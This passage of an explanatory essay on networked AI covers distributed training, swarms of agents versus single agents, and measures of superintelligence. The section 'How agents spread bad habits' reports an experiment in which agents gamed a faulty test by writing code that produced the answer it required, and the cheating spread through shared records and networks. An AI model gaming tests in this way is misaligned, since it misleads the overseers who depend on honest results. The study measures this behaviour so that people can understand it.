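Pooling can help with catastrophic forgetting, but does not solve it. It helps as long as some copies keep practising old skills while others learn new ones, because the average update then reflects both.

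### Training across distant sites

Copies in one building can exchange gradients after every update, but very large systems may need more power and space than one site can provide. Light in a fibre takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 4,000 kilometres, roughly the width of the United States. The amount of data is usually a bigger problem than this delay. An update for a model with 12 billion parameters, at 16 bits per value, takes 38 seconds to send over a link of five billion bits per second, almost 2,000 times as long as the delay.

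Home connections are far slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that at a typical upload speed of 60 million bits per second, machines can exchange an update in under ten minutes only if the model has no more than about 600 million parameters.

DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduces the traffic by communicating less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for H steps, then sends only the total change in its weights. The system averages these changes and combines the result with the direction of earlier rounds, which works better than simply averaging the weights. If H is 100, the sites send a hundredth as much data as they would if they sent it after every step.

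Waiting this long would do harm in the taxi example, because the two copies saw rides with very different prices per kilometre. DiLoCo's sites train on different parts of the same dataset, so training moves their weights in similar directions. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that the procedure closely resembles merging separately trained models, and asks whether merging methods that reduce interference between models could improve it.

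A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model one part at a time and compresses each value to four bits. Sites keep training while the data travel, so a delay of a few milliseconds hardly matters. But every site still has to wait for the slowest one, and a breakdown at one site can stop them all.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this weakness in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Their groups of chips train independently, while a central program combines whatever parts of the model have arrived and sends back the result. They simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, or one failure every 26 seconds across the system. Ordinary data-parallel training used only 58% of the available chip time productively, even when it could continue without the failed chips. The new system, with eight groups, used 88%. Under these conditions,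 a model with five billion parameters averaged 69.7% on text tests after ordinary training and 69.8% with the new system. The new system also needed only about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

Google DeepMind (2026) also used the system to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States. The links carried only two to five billion bits per second, which existing internet connections between data centres can provide. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation.

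A model with twelve billion parameters is only about 7% the size of GPT-3, so the experiment does not show that the method would work for the largest models. Encouragingly, though, Douillard and colleagues found that their system performed better relative to ordinary training as models grew.

For slower or less reliable links, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies differ slightly instead of making them identical again after every round. It wastes less computing time than DiLoCo and copes better with communication failures, with comparable or nearly identical results.

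Better fibre links would allow much faster exchange. Hinton's figure of a trillion bits assumes one bit per connection, and Reddy's experiments suggest that between one and five may be enough. Reddy estimates that one wavelength of light in a 1,000-kilometre fibre could carry about 158 billion five-bit values per second, so an update for a trillion-parameter model would take a little over six seconds. But the five-bit figure comes from a network with only 22,000 parameters, and how much accuracy a large language model needs late in training is still unknown. The few bits that set the scale of the other values also have to arrive intact. In one simulated run, errors in one in a million of them ruined the training.

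Distance therefore looks manageable for training, at least at the sizes researchers have tested. It matters more when machines have to wait for each other's responses, because more bandwidth can't make a signal travel faster than light.

### Learning from another copy's records

Copies could also share records of what they did and what happened next. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use a game to explain why learning from such records can go wrong. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model then trains on records of many rounds without seeing what the expert knew.

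In the records, the prize is always in the box that the expert opens. When the model plays without information about where the prize is, it picks a box at random and then predicts with complete certainty that the prize is inside, though the real chance is one half. The model treats its own choice as evidence about the boxes, as if it had the expert's knowledge.

The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which affect what happens next but provide no evidence about what was already true. Ortega and colleagues show that developers can teach a model this distinction by training it with different error signals for its actions and its observations. The problem also disappears if the record includes everything the expert knew.

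Machines have an advantage over people here, because a developer can save all the text that a copy had available when it acted, whereas a surgeon's notes leave out most of what the surgeon saw and felt. But even a complete record of good decisions may contain few of the mistakes that a less skilled learner would make. It is then a poor guide to recovering from them, and the learner may still need to practise.

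### What happens after release

The pooling Hinton describes happens mainly during training, after which developers usually freeze the weights. There is little public evidence that any leading general-purpose model keeps updating its weights as people use it. Millions of copies may therefore help users with millions of different problems in a day without any copy improving as a result.

Released systems can still share what they learn, but more slowly. An agent that learns why a program keeps crashing can write the answer in a shared store, where other copies can look it up within seconds. This is much faster than retraining and preserves rare facts that averaging would dilute. But the other copies have to find the note and recognise that it applies, and notes help less with skills than with facts.

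Developers can also collect records of conversations and agents' work, select the useful ones, and train the next version on them. This can improve skills as well as factual knowledge, but users benefit only when the new version comes out. Many conversations are confidential, and the records often leave out the result. If someone asks for medical advice and never returns, the developer can't tell whether the advice worked.

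Retraining may take weeks or months, but a company has to do it only once. It could then send a trillion-parameter model, stored at 16 bits per parameter, to another data centre in under an hour over a link that carries five billion bits per second. Every copy there would start with all the skills of the original.

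## Do many networked AIs think better than one?

A company that can copy a skilled model to thousands of computers can also put all the copies to work on one problem. Whether the copies think better together than one does alone is a separate question from whether they can learn together by averaging their weights. Ant colonies are a useful first case because each ant is simple, yet the colony can do things that no single ant could.

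### What an ant colony can work out

It takes between about 344,000 and 960,000 ants to match the number of neurons in one human brain, depending on which count of an ant's neurons is right. Some leafcutter and driver ant colonies have several million workers, so they have more neurons than a human brain on either count.

Ant colonies solve some problems through scent trails. Suppose one path to food takes a minute each way and another takes two. Ants leave scent as they walk, and at a fork they tend to follow the stronger scent. In 20 minutes, an ant can make ten round trips on the short path or five on the long one, so the short path collects scent twice as fast. More ants then choose it, which strengthens the scent further. The colony usually settles on the short path, although no ant has compared the two. The scent evaporates, so the trail fades once the food is gone.

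Ants also respond to how often they meet each other. Harvester ant foragers wait near the nest entrance and go out more readily when they keep meeting others returning with seeds. When food is scarce, these meetings are rarer and fewer ants leave. The rate of meetings therefore serves as an estimate of how much food is outside.

However, a colony's neurons don't add up to a human mind. A human neuron has about 1,700 synapses on average, and signals cross them within milliseconds. An ant's neurons connect only to others in the same head. Ants influence one another through touch and scent, and the strength of a trail conveys little more than a single number. The colony's 86 billion neurons are therefore split among 344,000 small brains that exchange very little information. These brains also repeat much the same circuits, and adding more copies doesn't produce the circuits people use for language.

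### Ants and people in the same maze

To compare a group's thinking with an individual's, researchers need a problem that both can attempt. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* suggests puzzles that experimenters can build at any size, such as moving a load through a tight passage. Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, used one to test people and longhorn crazy ants, which are about three millimetres long. Both had to move a T-shaped load through three chambers connected by two narrow slits. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), the ants worked alone, in groups of about seven or in groups of about 80. The people worked alone, in groups of six to nine or in a group of 26. Some of the human groups could not speak or gesture, and wore surgical masks and sunglasses to hide their faces.

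A single person easily outperformed a single ant. But large groups of ants did much better than single ants, while people who could not communicate did worse in groups than alone. The slowest human groups did worse than the best ant groups. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, groups of people who could talk freely performed about as well as their average member, but not as well as their best.

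The ants did better in groups because the group had a kind of short-term memory that single ants lacked. Once many ants were pulling in one direction, they kept going, which helped them avoid repeating mistakes. People already had memory and plans, so working in a group added less, and they also had to agree on a plan. Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, told Nautilus that each person understood the puzzle and had different ideas about how to solve it, and that the groups often settled for bad solutions.

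Individual ants still matter within the group. In *Ant collective cognition allows for efficient navigation through disordered environments*, ants carried a ring that smelled of cat food through a labyrinth of scattered cubes. Feinerman explains in CORDIS's *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness* that collective motion gets a load past most obstacles and towards the nest, but that the group would get stuck in dead ends if individual ants did not know the way out.

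The total number of neurons predicts these results poorly. Eighty ants have about 20 million neurons, less than a thousandth as many as one person, yet they sometimes beat groups of people. The 26 people had 2.2 trillion neurons in total but did no better than an average person. However, this puzzle is hard for human groups because everyone has to move the same load at the same time, whereas people in a research institute can work on different parts of a problem.

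### How much faster a group can be

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, limits what a group can gain by dividing up its work. If a share s of a task has to happen one step at a time, and n workers split the rest equally, then

speed-up = n / (1 + (n − 1)s)

Suppose a project would take one worker 100 days, and many workers could share 95 days of that work. A million workers would finish the shared part almost instantly, but the other five days would remain, so the project would be at most 20 times faster.

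| Workers | Speed-up if 50% can't be split | Speed-up if 5% can't be split | Speed-up if 1% can't be split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 50.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 19.6 | 91.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 |

In real tasks, some steps can start only after certain earlier steps are done. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates swarms, groups of agents that work in parallel, on tasks of this kind. If a task has 100 equally long steps and its longest chain of dependent steps is 20 long, no number of agents can finish it more than five times faster than one agent.

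The formula can underestimate the benefit of adding workers because it holds the task fixed. With more workers, an organisation may take on a bigger project in which a smaller share of the work has to happen in order. A thousand chemists would probably test more compounds, not just the same ones sooner. But the formula can also overestimate the benefit, because it leaves out the work of coordinating them. If every agent sends one message to every other, four agents receive 12 messages in total, 16 receive 240, and 10,000 receive almost 100 million.

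*s³* (2026), which trained agents in swarms of four and tested them in swarms of up to 16, explains that agents have to exchange messages when each holds a different piece of the information. An agent waiting for reports from three others can be in eight situations, depending on which reports have arrived. With 15 others, there are 32,768 situations, so the agent has to learn a general rule, such as waiting until everyone has reported. If any agent could find the solution alone, messages only help the group avoid searching the same places twice.

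Coordination overhead can start to rise in fairly small teams. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built web applications, and each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, tokens per agent and total tokens both rose. These token counts don't show which team size produced the best software. *SwarmBench* (2026) similarly found that the time a swarm saved depended less on how many agents ran at once than on how well the lead agent divided the work to avoid needless waiting and repetition.

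### What happens when copies make the same mistakes

Groups can also improve accuracy, because independent errors tend to cancel out. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if they all learned the same false fact from one textbook, the majority will be wrong.

Statisticians can express this as the number of independent opinions that a group is worth. Suppose n copies of a model estimate a quantity, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of r, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. Averaging the copies reduces the random error as much as averaging this many independent ones would:

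effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 copies are worth only 1,000 / 500.5, or about two independent ones. The formula is the same as Amdahl's law, with correlation in place of the share of work that can't be split, so the table above also applies here. At a correlation of 0.05, a million copies are worth only about 20 independent ones. Reducing the correlation to 0.01 would raise that to about 100, while adding more copies would leave it at about 20.

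Copies of one model have the same weights, and so the same gaps in knowledge. Developers can prompt the copies to approach a question in different ways, or can combine different models. *Redefining the Pareto Frontier with AWX* (2026) tested a swarm of varied, cheap models that coordinate partly through traces they leave for each other, much as ants use scent. The system accepts the cheap models' answer when they agree enough, and otherwise uses more expensive models. It matched the best single model on one of nine benchmarks and beat it on the other eight, at a median of 34% of the cost of a leading model. This works only if, on the questions where the cheap models agree, their answers are at least as accurate as the best single model's. The paper lists shared bias as one of the main risks, since models can agree on the same mistake.

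The formula matters less when a computer can check the answers. If each of 1,000 copies has an independent 1% chance of finding a proof, at least one will almost certainly succeed, and a proof checker can identify the correct proof even if every other copy is wrong. There may be no such checker for a medical diagnosis or an economic forecast, in which case the group has to decide which members to believe.

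### When teams beat a single agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from Google and MIT, compared single agents with teams on six kinds of task. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and four ways of organising a team. In independent teams, the agents worked alone and a program joined their outputs. Centralised teams had an agent in charge, decentralised teams debated, and hybrid teams did both. Each team had the same total budget as a single agent and had to divide it among its members. The latest version of the paper covers 260 combinations of model, task and organisation.

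| Task | Single agent's score | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's score, so the best financial teams scored 63.1%. Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%.

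Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could study company filings while another read regulatory news and a third looked at operations. The Minecraft tasks were short sequences of steps. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent researched the recipe, which took a moment, and another checked supplies that all of them could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the discussion used tokens that the team needed for thinking.

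Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to do worse than single agents on tasks where a single agent already scored above about 45%. This resembles the maze experiment, in which ants had much more to gain from a group than people did. However, the best teams did slightly better than a single agent on the office tasks, where the single agent scored 62.9%. Part of the pattern may be simple arithmetic, because a score of 60% can't rise by 80%.

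The experiment also found that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralised ones. These factors estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the rate of failed tasks, which was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. The program that combined the independent agents' outputs neither compared them nor took a vote, so these teams lacked the main way that combining independent opinions improves accuracy.

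A formula fitted to the results predicted the best organisation for 87% of the combinations not used to fit it, though it accounted for only about 37% of the variation in scores. The teams had at most four agents, and the models are well behind the best of late 2026. More importantly, because the budgets were equal, the experiment tested whether it helps to divide a fixed amount of thinking among several agents. The argument for networked superintelligence assumes that a network also brings far more computing power.

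### Swarm scaling

Toby Ord's essay *Swarm Scaling* (September 2026) considers what happens when the extra agents do bring extra computing power. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, quotes its main results. Ord treats a swarm as another way of spending more compute on an answer, like letting one agent reason for longer. If a swarm has n agents, it performs about as well as one agent that uses

n^λ

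times as many tokens as each member of the swarm. Economists use the same exponent, λ, for the way researchers get in each other's way, and call it the "stepping on toes" parameter. Ord finds that ten agents are worth three to five times the tokens of one, which makes λ about 0.5 to 0.7.

In one of Ord's examples, a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each agent in the swarm therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, and because the four worked at the same time, they could in theory finish in half the time. On this account, speed is the main reason to use a swarm. If the pattern continued, 1,000 agents would match the performance of one agent that used 27 to 125 times as many tokens as each of them did, and larger swarms would waste more tokens.

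*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) is more sceptical. Naam, a futurist, argues that parallel agents help solve many problems sooner, but that their advantage on harder problems often shrinks quickly and may stop growing altogether. If so, even billions of copies of today's models might fail to make repeated breakthroughs. Naam also reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. This is weak evidence against swarms, since the researchers may have used many of those tokens for other work. Naam accepts that the experimental evidence is limited.

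Ord is less reassured, having hoped to find a low λ, which would have made it less likely that swarms of AI researchers could set off an explosive improvement in AI. An exponent of 0.5 to 0.7 gives steeply diminishing returns, but a company can still get more performance by running more agents.

Other experiments suggest that the exponent depends on the task. *SwarmResearch* (2026) found that several short parallel runs usually beat fewer long ones on the same budget, up to a point, perhaps because a single long run can spend most of its time on a poor first idea. The best number of parallel runs differed between tasks. An agent that chose where to add runs as it went beat the best fixed plan on four out of five tasks, and increased total output by only 7.7%.

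In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), swarms of 5, 18 and 48 agents worked on a materials physics problem. After using as many tokens as two isolated agents, the swarms of five had best scores of 12.1 against 1.0 in one version of the problem and 3.4 against 3.2 in another. The larger swarms were behind the isolated agents at that token count. In one case, the 48 agents scored 1.4 against the isolated agents' 2.4. The larger swarms pulled ahead only after using several times as many tokens, but they reached a better final result and took less time.

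The software that connects the agents also matters. *SoL-Pi* (2026) describes a two-hour search for a faster version of a program. A single agent got it down to 1,333 processor cycles for $39.20, and a swarm got it down to 1,127 for $60.11. A second swarm with less efficient software reached only 1,366 cycles for $82.12, slightly worse than the single agent at about twice the cost.

Developers can also train agents to cooperate. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained the agent that directs a swarm of its Kimi K2.5 model, but left the agents under it unchanged. According to Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself*, the swarm scored 78.4% on a test of difficult web research, compared with 60.6% for a single agent, and answered in less than a quarter of the time. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* notes that developers often still assign the roles by hand,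 and predicts that swarms will become more common as tasks get longer. The teams in Kim and colleagues' experiment may therefore have had meagre results partly because their agents had little practice in teamwork.

Much larger swarms have had some striking successes. Davenport (2026) reports in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Genewein and colleagues describe the result as a proof that solutions can "blow up" in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI could not rule out that its system had benefited from a researcher's private data, according to a VentureBeat report that Davenport cites. No public comparison exists with a single agent that had the same budget, so it is hard to tell how much the swarm contributed beyond speed and quantity of work.

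Results are less impressive when the agents have no simple way to check whether they have finished. Earlier in 2026, the software company Cursor had a swarm build a web browser from scratch. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin calls the browser a successful proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software".

### How agents spread bad habits

Agents that read each other's work can share good ideas, but they also become less independent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, shows how quickly this can happen. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid gave them programming problems in which one test was faulty and failed correct code. Agents could be honest and either submit correct code or report the fault, or they could break the instructions and cheat by writing code that produced the answer the faulty test required.

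When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When agents with the same model weights worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

Rejecting cheats only partly solved the problem. When an AI reviewer read the code, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw these cheats in the record still cheated. Even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass the test. Agents copied the same cheat much more often when it was marked as accepted, so the "accepted" label seems to act as permission.

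Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent cheated to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for those without one. When honest agents posted warnings, only 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds. In smaller teams, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and two after a second. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82% of agents still cheated.

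Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. The experiments used only one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they do not show how often such cheating would happen in ordinary use.

The correlation between agents in a network can change. A thousand agents may start with fairly independent errors and end up with the same one because they have read each other's work. The groups in the human maze experiment had a similar problem when people gave up their own well-considered plans to agree with the others. A good network has to let useful discoveries spread while keeping some members independent enough to notice a mistake.

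### The case for a superintelligent organisation

Human organisations can do things that no individual can, as the growth of shared human knowledge shows. Genewein and colleagues argue that organisations of AGI-level agents could do the same on a much larger scale. In their view, a company with no human employees might become a "group agent", with goals and beliefs that differ from those of any of its members, and might solve problems that no member could solve alone.

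Division of labour is part of the reason. No single agent can hold a whole research field in its context window, but a thousand agents can each handle a different part. An organisation can also fine-tune one copy into a specialist, using records of many other copies' experience, and then copy that specialist as needed.

Fast communication could also change how organisations work. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could, fairly literally, talk to every employee. If a human manager can supervise ten people, an organisation with a million workers needs six layers of management. If an AI manager could supervise a thousand agents, an organisation of the same size would need two layers, and fewer details would get lost on the way up. Agents might instead trade in markets, where prices coordinate them without anyone in charge.

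This advantage has limits because an agent can receive more messages than it can understand. If 100,000 agents each send a 500-token report to the agent acting as chief executive, that agent has 50 million tokens to read, and current models already become less reliable at reasoning when texts are far shorter than that. Some agents would have to summarise the reports of others, much as middle managers do.

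Copies of one agent may also share a goal more fully than people do. Feinerman attributes some of the ants' success to the workers in a nest being sisters with common interests. A company of identical agents might avoid much of the rivalry and office politics that slow human organisations. But the more alike the agents are, the more likely they are to make the same mistakes, so an organisation that cooperates perfectly might be bad at correcting itself. Mixing different models would help with this but would create some conflict.

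Genewein and colleagues ask readers to imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person. They find it hard to deny that this would amount to superintelligence, even though no single member would be smarter than a human. They also suggest that a collective's ability might grow in proportion to its size or faster, but experiments so far mostly show it growing more slowly than that. They acknowledge that researchers have a poor understanding of how abilities emerge in such systems.

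The speed of each agent matters more to this case than the number of agents. Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence is outperforming tens of thousands of experts on a ten-year project and finishing in perhaps a tenth of the time. If 5% of the work must be done in order, 20,000 human experts already work 19.98 times as fast as one person, and a million agents at human speed would raise this only to 20. Agents that each thought ten times as fast would raise it to almost 200, as long as the steps done in order are thinking rather than waiting for experiments.

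## What could "exponentially more intelligent" mean?

Anyone who expects networked machines to be exponentially more intelligent than people, or 10,000 times smarter, as Son does, has to say what quantity the machines would have more of. IQ is the best-known candidate, but it only ranks people against each other. Test designers set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. An IQ of 130 therefore means someone scored higher than about 98% of the population, not that they have 130 units of intelligence.

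Ratios of IQ scores are meaningless because a score of zero would not mean an absence of intelligence. An IQ of 140 is twice an IQ of 70, but if the designers had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score about 767 and 300, a ratio of about 2.6. An IQ of a million is also meaningless, because IQ ranks a person relative to other people, and if scores follow a bell curve, only about one person in 76 billion scores above 200.

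IQ tests are an even poorer guide to machines. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out that language models can already beat the average person on such tests without being as capable as people overall. Skill at the puzzles may go with other abilities in humans, but it need not in machines.

### Growth in inputs and growth in ability

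A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. "Exponentially" therefore describes change over time, and one mind cannot be exponentially smarter than another, just as one building cannot be exponentially taller than another. The claim has to be that machine ability is growing exponentially, and the usual evidence is the exponential growth of computing power.

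In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kelly (2017) objected that only the inputs to AI were growing exponentially. He asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil for evidence that intelligence itself was growing this way. Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms, so the levels arrive one at a time.

Data from several fields fit this description. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with three-day weather forecasts that were a third of a degree more accurate, predictions of protein shapes that scored 6.7 points higher out of 100, and chess and Go programs rated about 240 points higher. Each further improvement of the same size took another tenfold increase.

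*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether progress looks exponential also depends on the unit. Suppose a program makes mistakes on 10% of its tasks and halves that rate every year. Its accuracy goes from 90% to 95%, 97.5% and 98.75%, which looks like a plateau. The average number of tasks per mistake goes from 10 to 20, 40 and 80, which is exponential growth. The number of halvings goes up by one a year, which is linear growth. All three descriptions are correct, and which one matters depends on what the program is for.

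### A score for every possible mind

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that applies to any agent, whether animal or machine:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning a set of rules and a reward for doing well. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and the sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate. The formula defines an agent's intelligence as its average success across all possible tasks, with simple tasks counting most. A task with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

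Unlike IQ, this score has a true zero, for an agent that never earns any reward, so ratios between scores are meaningful. But they give Son's claim little support. The weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1, and a machine could score 10,000 times as much as a human only if the human scored 0.0001 or less. Humans may score higher than that, because they can do many of the simple tasks that count most toward the average.

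Nobody can check this, because no program can calculate K for every environment. The weights also depend on the programming language used for the descriptions, and the score ignores how much time and energy an agent needs to think. Running a hospital adds almost nothing to the score, because it would take a very long program to describe. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the score only to support the general idea that intelligence lies on a continuum. They suggest that one could count only tasks of present or future human interest, but someone would then have to choose them.

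### What "10,000 times stronger" means in chess

Chess gives the phrase a definite meaning, because a chess rating predicts results. In the Elo system, a player whose rating is D points higher than an opponent's should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. A lead of 200 points gives about 76%, and a lead of 400 gives about 91%. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) puts an average club player at around 1500. A beginner has about 800, and the highest rating any human has reached is 2882, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020).

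Elo ratings are logarithmic, so their ratios mean as little as those of IQ scores, but they convert easily to a scale with meaningful ratios. Fogelson and colleagues describe this scale as a lottery in which each player holds tickets in proportion to their strength and one draw decides the game. A player with ten times as many tickets as their opponent wins ten games out of eleven, which corresponds to a lead of 400 Elo points. A player 10,000 times as strong as their opponent therefore leads by 1,600 points, roughly the gap between the best human ever and a player slightly below the club average. On the same scale, the best human is about 160,000 times as strong as a beginner.

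Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, or about 73 per doubling. If that rate held, the results would be:

| Computing power | Rating gain | Strength | Score against the original program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0 | 1× | 50% |
| 10× | 242 | 4× | 80% |
| 100× | 484 | 16× | 94% |
| 1,000× | 726 | 65× | 98.5% |
| 10,000× | 968 | 263× | 99.6% |

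If computing power grew exponentially, the rating would rise linearly, strength would rise exponentially, and the score would level off below 100%. Both defenders and critics of exponential progress could therefore cite this table.

However, the rate does not hold. *time odds matches* gave two leading programs different amounts of time per move. Komodo Dragon 2.5 gained 55 points when its time doubled from one second to two, then 47, 44 and 34 from the next three doublings. Stockfish 14 gained 37, 35, 15 and 27 from the same four doublings. In a larger set of over 110,000 games, *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* found that the gain from each doubling kept shrinking until it was almost zero.

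Draws are part of the reason, since a program that rarely makes losing mistakes is hard for even a better program to beat. *Useful data*, a collection of measurements on Stockfish, reports that version 17 led version 14 by 72 rating points in games from fairly balanced openings. From openings that gave one side an advantage, which produce fewer draws, the lead more than doubled to 164 points. In those games, version 14 would have needed about 16 times as long to play as well.

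### Better judgement in place of speed

Much of the progress in chess came from better software. Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. A modern version of the chess program Stockfish can match a top human by examining fewer than 100,000 positions per move. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, the Stockfish of 2020 would have played at Deep Blue's level on a home computer from 1994.

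Later that year, Stockfish's developers began using a small neural network to judge how good a position is. The new version was rated 174 to 217 points higher than the one before, depending on the openings. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) converts rating gains into equivalent gains in efficiency, and by its formula this gain was equivalent to having 3.4 to 4.5 times as much computing power. In ratings from Computer Chess Index (2026), the gain fell from 168 points in the fastest games to 90 in the slowest, presumably because with more time a program can search further ahead, which partly makes up for judging positions less accurately.

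Thompson and colleagues nevertheless found that computing power explained 88% of the variation in the programs' performance. This figure probably overstates hardware's contribution, because machines and programs both improved over the same six decades and their effects are hard to separate statistically.

### How far are chess programs above us?

The Computer Chess Index rates Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, between 3553 and 3665. These ratings come from games between programs, so they are only roughly comparable with human ones. Taken at face value, they make Stockfish 18 48 to 91 times as strong as the best human player ever.

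Handicap games test the gap directly. Leela Chess Zero, another leading program, has versions trained to start without some of their pieces. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, lost a match of fast games 14–2 when Leela started without a knight. He then lost 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook (Kaufman, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). In another challenge, Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. Only one of the grandmasters who tried won more games than he lost, by 20 to 14 (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*, 2026).

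People do much better with more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 slow games against players with an average rating of 2166, in which Leela started without a rook. Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five, which corresponds to a rating of 2321. With the same handicap in fast games against top grandmasters, it had performed at 2909. The organisers estimate that a strong grandmaster, rated about 2600, would break even in slow chess if Leela started without a knight.

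Chess programs are far better than any human, but nowhere near 10,000 times better than the best player. That would take a rating of almost 4,500, which may be impossible in chess because careful defence so often leads to a draw. A game with fewer draws might allow a larger gap in ratings, but a rating in any game describes only one ability.

### How long a task can a machine finish?

A broader measure is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete. Fogelson and colleagues describe how researchers record the time people need for each of many tasks, then find the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. Progress on this measure appears to have been exponential, so Kelly's claim that no measure of AI's output shows exponential growth no longer holds.

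A simple model explains why small improvements can make such a difference. Suppose a task consists of n steps, each with an independent chance ε of a fatal mistake. The longest task that a system can finish with probability q has about

n = −ln(q) / ε

steps. With a mistake rate of 1%, a system has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. If the rate falls to 0.1%, it has an even chance of finishing 693. Success on a single step has risen only from 99% to 99.9%, but the system can do tasks ten times as long.

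Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who would judge this improvement differently. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants it to be right each time, so this engineer has little to gain once accuracy is close to 100%. The other wants to hand over ever longer projects and will keep benefiting from better models. They also use the Chinchilla scaling formula to estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute, although better methods could reduce this.

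"10,000 times" has a clear meaning here too, as the difference between an hour's work and about five years of full-time work. But people also finish five-year projects, so completing a long task does not by itself show that a machine can do anything a person can't. Some long tasks, such as copying out a telephone directory, require little intelligence. The model also leaves out a system's ability to notice and correct its mistakes, and nobody can say how long a person would need for a problem that no person has ever solved.

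### How many people can it match?

Comparing a machine with a group of people avoids some of these difficulties. Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence uses tens of thousands of experts working for ten years as the comparison. For 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 person-years of skilled work.

They give the experts only the technology of 2010 because people with better tools can do more, so the standard would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, the experts could meet any standard by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter definition, under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of humans makes it no more capable. They prefer the first because people might use AI to become far more capable, in which case it could be a long time before any system met the second.

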